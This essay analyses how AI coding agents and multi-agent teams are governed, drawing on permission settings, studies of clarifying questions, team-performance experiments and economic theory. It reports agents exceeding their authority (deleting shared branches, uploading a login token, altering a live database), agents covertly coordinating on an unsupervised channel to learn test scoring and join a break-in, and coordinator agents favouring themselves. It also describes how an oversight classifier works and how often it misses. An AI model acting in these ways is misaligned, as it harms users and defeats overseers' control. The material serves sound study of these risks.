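As of early 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and OpenAI's equivalent, Codex, both enforced limits that didn't depend on the model's judgment. By default, Claude Code could read files freely but had to ask before changing them or running most commands. Users could let it edit without asking, restrict it to making plans, or turn off the permission requests altogether. Codex had separate settings for what the agent could access, such as one project folder or the whole computer, and when it had to ask permission.

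The first kind of limit is a sandbox, a closed area from which the agent can't affect anything else. Most mistakes inside it are harmless, and the agent rarely needs to ask questions. Anthropic reported in *Beyond Permission Prompts* (2025) that sandboxing cut approval requests by 84 percent in its internal use. A sandbox also fits Hayek's argument fairly well, because the agent can use everything it learns on the spot while the boundary keeps its mistakes from affecting other people.

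The developer chooses the default setting, an employer's administrators may forbid the riskiest settings, and the user chooses among the rest. The billing team normally has no say, although it may suffer if the sales team's agent has access to the data the teams share. An administrator with authority over both teams can address this by letting the sales agent read the shared data but not change it. This restriction sets in advance which changes need joint direction, but it also blocks some harmless ones.

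### How people use the settings

In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), Anthropic studied how people used Claude Code and how outside companies used its models as agents. It had Claude classify the records, partly so its staff would not have to read customers' conversations.

New users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages) compared with 5 percent for beginners.

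These two findings are compatible. A beginner who approves every action can stop a bad one by refusing it, and so has less need to interrupt, while someone who has turned off approval requests has to watch the work and step in. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring. That is reasonable, but people who disliked the agent's mistakes may have given up long before their 750th session, and those who stayed may have been more trusting from the start.

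Claude Code also stopped on its own to ask for clarification, and on the most complex tasks it did so more than twice as often as people interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches, which made up 35 percent of its stops. Only 11 percent were to get approval for an action. So most of its questions were about what the user wanted, and relatively few were requests for permission.

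The part of the study about other companies' agents covered nearly a million actions. Anthropic estimated that 73 percent of them had a person involved in some way and that 0.8 percent were irreversible, such as an email to a customer. If the second figure is roughly right, an agent that asked before every irreversible action would ask about one action in 125. This would add few questions for most users, but an agent whose whole job is to send emails would ask before each one. The 0.8 percent estimate is uncertain because Claude had to judge reversibility from the record of an action, often without seeing the system it affected.

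The study can't establish whether Claude asked at the right moments. That would require knowing what would have happened if it had carried on.

### Experiments with vague instructions

In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (2025), Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared how agents handled the same tasks with and without a chance to ask questions. They took real reports of software faults and produced vaguer versions that left out details a programmer would need. Some agents received the full report, some only the vague one, and some the vague one with the chance to question a simulated user, played by another model that had the full report.

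Agents that asked questions solved up to 74 percent more of the vague tasks than agents that couldn't ask. A gain of that size would raise a hypothetical 23 tasks solved out of 100 to 40. But the models had more trouble recognising when to ask than using the answers. They were poor at telling vague reports from complete ones, and they tended to go ahead without asking unless their instructions encouraged questions.

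Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, tried to fix this by having one agent look for missing information and another write the code. On a similar set of vague tasks, the two agents solved about 69 percent, compared with about 61 percent for a single agent that did both jobs. The gain may arise because an agent busy solving a problem tends to explain away the gaps in it, which an agent with no solution to finish has less reason to do.

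In both experiments, the simulated user was always available and had the answer, which is the most favourable case for asking. Real users are sometimes unavailable, and they sometimes don't know what they want until they see a first attempt. The experiments show that a good answer helps a great deal when the instructions lack something important, but they probably overstate how much a company would gain by simply telling its agents to ask more often.

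### Going beyond the authorised scope

An agent that guesses at a vague instruction may produce bad work, but one that exceeds its authority may damage things outside its task. In *Claude Code Auto Mode* (2026), Anthropic gave examples from its incident records. One agent misread an instruction and deleted shared branches (separate lines of work) in a code repository. Another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change the structure of a live database.

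These errors have different remedies. A clearer instruction might have saved the branches. Misuse of the login token is harder to prevent, because the agent had a use for the token and nothing stopped it from taking it. People often leave keys where a colleague could use them and expect that the colleague won't, so an agent that treats access as permission will often go wrong in an ordinary office.

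OpenAI had a more serious case in 2026. In September, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Two months before the report, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test.

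The report on GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't establish how often the model overstepped its limits, or whether it misunderstood or disregarded them. But OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to release the model and had already written detailed rules about scope, so its decision suggests that writing the rules and training on them had not been enough. The case is also a reason not to rely on an agent's questions as the main safeguard, since a model that disregards its scope may not ask first.

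### How much a reviewer can check

Asking too many questions causes a different kind of failure, in which users stop reviewing requests carefully. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approved 93 percent of its requests, but that figure alone doesn't show how carefully they reviewed them. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 20 are harmful. A careful reviewer who refuses all 20, along with 50 harmless ones, approves 93 percent. A bored reviewer who refuses 70 at random also approves 93 percent, but on average stops one or two of the harmful requests. To tell the two reviewers apart, someone would have to plant harmful requests and count how many each one caught.

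Psychologists have studied this problem in aviation, where pilots supervise automatic systems. Farrag cites Joyner and colleagues (2024), who distinguish accepting a system's output without checking it from losing vigilance while monitoring it. Users who approve each of an agent's actions risk the first, because approving can become a habit, and those who turn approvals off and watch risk the second. Experienced users of Claude Code move from approving to monitoring, which exchanges one risk for the other. This may still be an improvement, because monitoring lets people concentrate on the part of the work that worries them.

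Besides the rise in review time, Farrag cites a 2024 report by DORA, a research programme at Google. In that report, a 25 percent increase in AI adoption was associated with slightly better code but a 7.2 percent fall in the stability of software delivery. Reviewers may be checking each piece of code but missing how the pieces fit together. That would be a failure of coordination, though a correlation across companies can't establish it.

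People also misjudge how much time supervision takes. Farrag describes a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which 16 experienced programmers worked on software they knew well. They expected AI tools to make them 24 percent faster, but the tools made them 19 percent slower. Farrag attributes the slowdown partly to the time they spent checking. The trial was small and used tools from early 2025, so its estimate of speed is out of date. The programmers' misjudgment is less likely to depend on the model, and it suggests that managers who ask their teams whether reviewing takes too long may not get a reliable answer.

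Anthropic responded by having a second model do much of the reviewing. In the auto mode introduced in March 2026, a classifier checks actions that could do damage and blocks those that go beyond what the user asked for. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't sway its decision. This addresses a problem that Alonso and colleagues found in firms, where division managers slant their reports to get the decision they want. After a block, the agent has to look for a safer way to do the work. If the classifier blocks it three times in a row or 20 times in total, a person decides instead.

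In Anthropic's tests, the classifier blocked about 0.4 percent of ordinary actions and missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could easily be 10 or 30 percent. At the measured rates, if an agent took 10,000 actions and ten of them overstepped, the classifier would catch about eight, miss about two and wrongly block about 40. Most of its blocks would be mistakes, but these would do little harm because the agent can usually find another route. A person who had to answer 10,000 questions would probably not do as well. Even so, a single missed action could do serious damage, for example by wiping a customer database.

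### Sorting the cases

An agent should act without asking when it can undo the action and the action affects only its own task. Both companies' rules support this, and asking would take attention that a reviewer needs elsewhere. The agent should also tell the user what it did, because people can't reverse an error in time if they don't notice it.

The evidence is nearly as good for asking before an irreversible action that the instructions don't clearly cover. The developers' rules again agree on this, and if irreversible actions are as rare as Anthropic estimates, the questions would be few enough for most users to accept. The experiments also support asking when an instruction lacks something only the user knows, preferably at the start, as in the London booking. The evidence on whether agents can recognise such instructions is weaker.

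When an action is forbidden or a technical barrier blocks it, the agent should stop that line of work and report the obstacle. It may ask for permission but shouldn't look for a workaround. The right behaviour is clear in these cases, but models may not comply, so a sandbox or a restricted account is safer than an instruction.

Reversibility is a poor guide to whether the agent should rename the column. The agent can change the name back in a second, so a rule that allows reversible actions would let it go ahead, even though the change stops the billing program and delays perhaps a thousand invoices. That loss reflects the coordination need, δ, which an agent can miss if it looks only at its own files. None of the experiments above tested this, since each had one agent with one task and one user who could answer for all of it.

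Delay is the other poorly understood case. Suppose a company's server is running out of space and the agent managing it can't reach anyone. If the agent can move old records to another disk, it should do so and leave a message. If deleting records is the only way to prevent a crash within the hour, OpenAI's 2025 rule would forbid deletion outside the agreed scope, whatever harm the crash might cause. Anthropic's advice also leans towards caution. The company would do better to decide beforehand which records an agent may delete in an emergency, as the ski resort did with its extra buses.

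## Coordination among many AI agents

Suppose the billing team also has an AI agent. The agent that wants to rename the shared column could do so anyway and leave the billing agent to adjust. The two agents could instead exchange messages and agree on a time, or the company could put a third agent in charge of both. These arrangements differ in who decides and who is told about the decision.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who hears about it | What happens to the column |
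|---|---|---|---|
| Separate agents | Each agent, for its own part | Nobody, until the work is finished | The report agent renames it and the billing program stops |
| Peers | Each agent for its own part, or all of them by vote | Every other agent | The two agents agree to change it on Friday night |
| Coordinator | One agent, for all the others | The coordinator hears from everyone, and the others hear its orders | The billing agent updates its program, then the report agent renames the column |

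Researchers usually describe multi-agent systems as independent, decentralised or centralised. In all three, the agents normally work for one owner, so there is little haggling. A coordinating agent also has firmer authority than a manager, because its subordinates keep no profits, can't go to court and don't resign. Experiments on such teams therefore mainly measure how much knowledge is lost as it passes between agents.

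### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google and MIT, is the largest comparison of agents working alone and in teams. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, with the same prompts and tools throughout. A whole team had about the same computing budget as a single agent, so teams couldn't score higher just by using more computation. The table gives average scores out of 100 on four of the six sets.

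| | One agent | Separate agents | Peers | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 55 | 61 | 63 |
| Web research | 32 | 21 | 35 | 32 |
| Software repair | 52 | 44 | 49 | 51 |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57 | 17 | 33 | 28 |

Financial analysis is easy to split among several agents. One can read the regulatory news while another goes through a company's filings and a third looks at its operations, and none of them needs the others' results to begin.

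Crafting a wall in the building game Minecraft takes three steps: looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting. The coordinator assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, the stock check to another and the crafting to a third, although the third could have checked the recipe and the stock itself. The team then used much of its budget on messages.

On the crafting tasks, whose steps depend heavily on each other (high δ), the coordinator did worse than the peers, and both did far worse than a single agent. Williamson's matching rule might lead one to expect a coordinator to be most useful on such tasks. The result fits better with the model by Dessein and Santos, in which an organisation may give every task to one person when the tasks depend heavily on each other. People divide work partly because nobody can be good at everything, but copies of one model all have the same skills, so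 a single agent loses little by doing the whole job.

Kim and colleagues also tracked how errors spread by estimating, from records of the agents' work, how much extra work failures between agents caused. With a single agent set at 1, the figure was 17.2 for separate agents, 7.8 for peers and 4.4 for teams with a coordinator. A coordinator can catch a mistake before combining the results, whereas the program that assembled the separate agents' answer only joined the parts together.

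Separate agents failed on 63 percent of tasks and single agents on 53 percent, a ratio of about 1.2, so the 17.2 is not a ratio of failure rates. The researchers' measure of spreading errors no longer predicted performance once they controlled for other differences between the teams, such as how efficiently they used their turns.

Adding direct messaging between agents didn't help in tests by Kim and colleagues. When agents with a coordinator could also message each other directly, the rate of misread messages and clashes over who was doing what was 12.4 percent, compared with 1.8 percent under a coordinator alone.

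Kim and colleagues' rule of thumb is to add agents only where a single agent would solve fewer than about 45 percent of the tasks. On two of the task sets, the rule correctly predicted in 15 of 16 cases whether the best team would beat a single agent. But each case had only 20 tasks, and the statistical relationship behind the threshold is no longer significant after correcting for having only six task sets.

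### A coordinator that didn't know what its team could do

Customer service tests adaptation more closely than a fixed puzzle does, because a customer's request can change halfway through a conversation. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the 45 percent rule in this setting. Another model simulated the customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. In the team, one agent talked to the customer and directed the other two, a second looked up and changed records, and a third advised on company policy.

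Over about 7,950 conversations, the team never beat a single agent in the main comparison. It did worse in 12 of the 13 cases that passed the researchers' checks and tied in the other, scoring 28 points lower on average. In two of those cases, a single agent solved only about a third of the tasks, so the rule favoured a team, but the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. The team's computation limit was four times what a single agent used in a fairly long conversation, yet the team reached it in about a third of its conversations. With no limit, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as much computation.

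One likely reason the researchers found is that the agent giving the orders couldn't see which operations the records agent could perform. About 13 percent of its orders to change a record named an operation that didn't exist, and the records agent carried out only a quarter of them exactly as issued. Hayek's objection to central planners applies here on a small scale, since the coordinator was directing work without knowing what the agent on the spot could do.

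Yang and Shi also tested a single agent that planned and reviewed its own work, much as the team did, under the team's spending limit. In one of the two cases where the rule favoured a team, this agent scored 36, compared with 34 for an ordinary single agent and 12 for the team. The team's loss therefore came from dividing the work, or from what the coordinator couldn't see once the work was divided, rather than from planning and reviewing. In a small trial, showing the coordinator the list raised the share of orders carried out as issued to 72 percent, but the researchers did not repeat the main experiment. Their result is strong evidence against an ill-informed coordinator but much weaker evidence about a well-informed one.

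### Taking turns

*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) reports a large experiment with a more favourable result for teams. Agents worked in a fixed order. Each saw the finished work of those before it, then chose its own role or contributed nothing. On tasks with several dependent stages, 16 agents working this way scored 0.875 on a scale from 0.25 to 1, compared with 0.767 for 16 agents under a coordinator. The advantage was similar with two other models. In a smaller trial, agents taking turns scored 0.724 and agents that all chose at once scored 0.503, partly because several of them picked the same role.

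Dochkina's explanation is that finished work is better information than a plan or promise, which may change. The washing-machine example partly supports this. If the Japanese manager could see the finished German drum before choosing his own, and the German manager allowed for this, the average loss would fall from 1.00 to 0.83 when δ is 1. A coordinator would then do better only if her error variance were below 0.125, half the earlier limit. But sixteen agents working in turn take much longer than sixteen working at once.

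In other trials, Dochkina disturbed teams of 32 agents by removing some of them or by replacing a quarter with a different model. Quality recovered within one round. However, losing a member is easy for a team of AI agents to handle, since any of the others can take over its work without training.

These results call for caution because another model did the grading, the tasks were artificial, and one person ran the study. The teams had between 4 and 256 agents, so the experiment can't show whether one agent would have done as well.

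The studies also disagree on the best team size. Kim and colleagues estimated that the number of turns grows much faster than the team, from about 7 for one agent to 69 for six and 157 for ten. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that computation per agent was lowest with about eight agents building web applications, though total computation kept rising as the team grew. Dochkina found no gain in quality between 64 and 256 agents.

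### Copies that make the same mistake

Unlike people making a decision together, who have had different educations, copies of one AI model share the same training. If the copies also get the same instructions and news, they differ only through randomness in how the model picks its words.

Correlated errors limit what separate decisions can add. Suppose several agents each estimate how much tin will be on sale next year, and a company averages the estimates. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the error variance of the average of *n* estimates is ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n* times that of a single estimate. With ten estimates whose errors are uncorrelated, that is 10 percent. With ten copies of the same agent whose errors have a correlation of 0.8, it is 82 percent, and with a thousand copies it is still about 80 percent.

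Giving copies of the same model different job titles doesn't make them different. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026) reports that a team scored 53.4 percent when its agents had expert roles chosen to suit the questions, and 54.4 percent when every agent was simply an assistant. The paper concludes that the apparent benefit of such teams came from making several attempts at each question. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* calls differences in role alone pseudo-diversity and proposes giving agents different models, tools or evidence.

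Mixing models can also lower performance. When Kim and colleagues combined stronger and weaker models for web research, mixed teams under a coordinator scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams made up of only the stronger model. Mixed teams of peers scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their stronger members.

Giving agents different evidence is often easier than using different models. The can maker, the mug maker and the solder maker responded differently to the same rise in the price of tin because their costs differed. Three copies of one model would also respond differently if each knew its own firm's costs. Their similarity matters when the right response depends on judging something they can all see, such as a rumour that a mine will close. If every copy believes the rumour, they will all order early, and the price will jump even though no factory needs more tin.

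Similarity between agents can also help them coordinate. Two copies of a model that have to pick matching drum sizes without communicating will probably both keep the standard size. But if a shelf collapses in a warehouse and fifty robots each use the same model to plan a detour, they may all choose the same aisle.

### Whether prices among agents carry information

Hayek's argument depends on prices reflecting what people want and how scarce things are. AI agents that buy for their owners may misjudge what those owners want. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey of open questions for economists, Hadfield and Koh (2025) note that prices remain informative if each buyer is small and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero.

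Suppose 1,000 agents should each buy 100 kilos of tin, and each typically buys 10 kilos too much or too little. If their mistakes are unrelated, total demand will typically be off by about 320 kilos, or 0.3 percent. If they all run the same model and it makes them overbuy by 10 kilos, demand will be 10 percent too high. The price will then rise as if tin were scarce, and the can maker will spend money on thinner coatings it doesn't need. This part of Hadfield and Koh's argument is theory, but it follows from ordinary supply and demand.

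The reported evidence is stronger for sellers. In simulated markets, separate pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and there is also real-world evidence from German petrol stations, where algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017. When sellers keep prices high in this way, prices give less information about scarcity.

Bargaining agents raise another problem. A company gains an advantage by sending an agent that is in no hurry to agree, so both sides may send one. In the example of the deeper washing-machine door, the two firms have a gain of 700,000 dollars to divide. If each tells its agent to accept no less than 60 percent, there will be no deal. Hadfield and Koh describe such a race to the bottom as a danger but don't claim that it has happened.

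Researchers are beginning to test how agents trade in experimental marketplaces. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market, open for other researchers to use, in which agents acting for consumers and businesses search, ask questions, sometimes negotiate, and complete purchases. Its designers built it to measure how much consumers gain and how easily others can manipulate the agents. Those measures help show whether buyers get good deals, but Hayek's argument is about what happens after a change. To test it, researchers could close a third of the simulated restaurants, for example, and see whether prices rose and whether the consumers who cared least about eating out stayed at home. If each pair of agents settled its price in a private conversation, the other agents would learn nothing from that price.

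Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, put groups of six agents into simulated worlds for 25 days. Every agent lost energy each day and dropped out when it had none left. Agents could earn more energy by solving cybersecurity puzzles, but each group had only three puzzles a day. In six of the twelve worlds in the main comparison, the agents elected one of themselves to hand out the puzzles. In the other six, they held the same election, but the winner had no power and the system assigned the puzzles at random.

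Giving elected coordinators real power made the worlds more unequal, by 0.085 on an index from 0 to 1, and the coordinators gave themselves more of the work. The result only just met the researchers' own standard of statistical significance. But the elected coordinators left work unassigned on about 2.7 fewer days than the random system, and the longest time any agent went without work was shorter. Tadelis and Williamson's model assumes that the coordinator maximises joint profit, but an AI agent with its own stake evidently may not.

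Zhang and Shang fixed the rewards for the puzzles, and the agents never developed a price for access to the puzzles. They lent each other energy, promised work and occasionally traded votes for it. In the six worlds with a powerful winner, the agents made ten promises of work and kept four. So neither simulation shows that prices among AI agents do what Hayek described.

### What may happen to firms

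If agents make it cheaper to find suppliers, draft contracts and monitor work, firms may buy more and make less. Klein and Wieczorek (2026) model this idea in *The Headless Firm*. They disclose that they founded a company that sells infrastructure for agent systems.

Linking every software component directly to every other takes 45 links for 10 components and 4,950 for 100. If all of them use one shared protocol, a common set of rules for exchanging requests, 100 components need only 100 links. Klein and Wieczorek start from this difference and argue that a small set of shared rules could replace much of management, with many small specialists competing under those rules.

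The argument holds only if doubling the number of agents on a task less than doubles the effort of checking their work. That may be possible if the same tests can be reused. It won't be if each agent's output has to fit every other's, because ten agents make 45 pairs to check, which brings back the problem the protocol solved.

Klein and Wieczorek also mention that AI can make large firms easier to run, which would favour larger ones. They expect the push towards small firms to be stronger where knowledge changes quickly, because an outside specialist can spread the cost of keeping up over many customers. Their theory of the headless firm is still untested, but they offer two testable predictions. Adding one more supplier should cost about the same however many there already are, and the total cost of coordination per task should stay steady as the number of suppliers grows.

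A shared protocol would also do little for the washing-machine maker. The maker could send its drawings to ten stamping firms in a second, but nine of them would still have to cut a new die. Klein and Wieczorek accept that investments like the die keep some activities inside one firm.

In *Redrawing the AI Map*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) give a different reason for firms not to break up, which is that someone has to be accountable for the result. An accounting firm could buy an agent that extracts figures from invoices, because the output is easy to check and it matters little who produced it, but the firm can't outsource responsibility for signing the audit. Hydari and Muzaffar therefore expect firms to keep work that is hard to check or for which responsibility can't be transferred, even when the software is easy to split into separate parts. This is also theory, illustrated with examples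 but not tested.

Hadfield and Koh leave open how AI agents will affect the size of firms and where the law should draw a firm's boundary.

### Coordination that nobody authorised

In all of these experiments, researchers chose the rules under which the agents worked. OpenAI's agents had changed their rules by the time they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. METR investigated and reported in August that agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages and files on an unapproved board. Hundreds of them then joined the attack. In METR's view, their main motive seems to have been to find out how the test was scored.

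OpenAI had set up the agents separately, but they made themselves peers and needed neither an appointed coordinator nor a price to act together. Lindblom's broad definition of coordination would cover much of what they did, but it applies whether or not the common aim was permitted. Barnard's supervisor is useful partly because the people she directs expect to hear from her when a plan is forming. Here the agents formed the plan among themselves, on a channel that no person was supervising.

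Using many agents also gave less protection than it might seem to. If one agent wrongly concludes that an attack is acceptable, another copy with the same training may well agree, so it isn't an independent check. Several hundred agents did not take part, so copies don't always act alike, but nobody should rely on some of them refusing.

A company that wants its agents to work separately has to block the channels between them. If it lets them talk, it should keep the messages where a person or a different model can read them. Neither precaution would have stopped the pricing algorithms from keeping prices high, because they can do that without exchanging messages.
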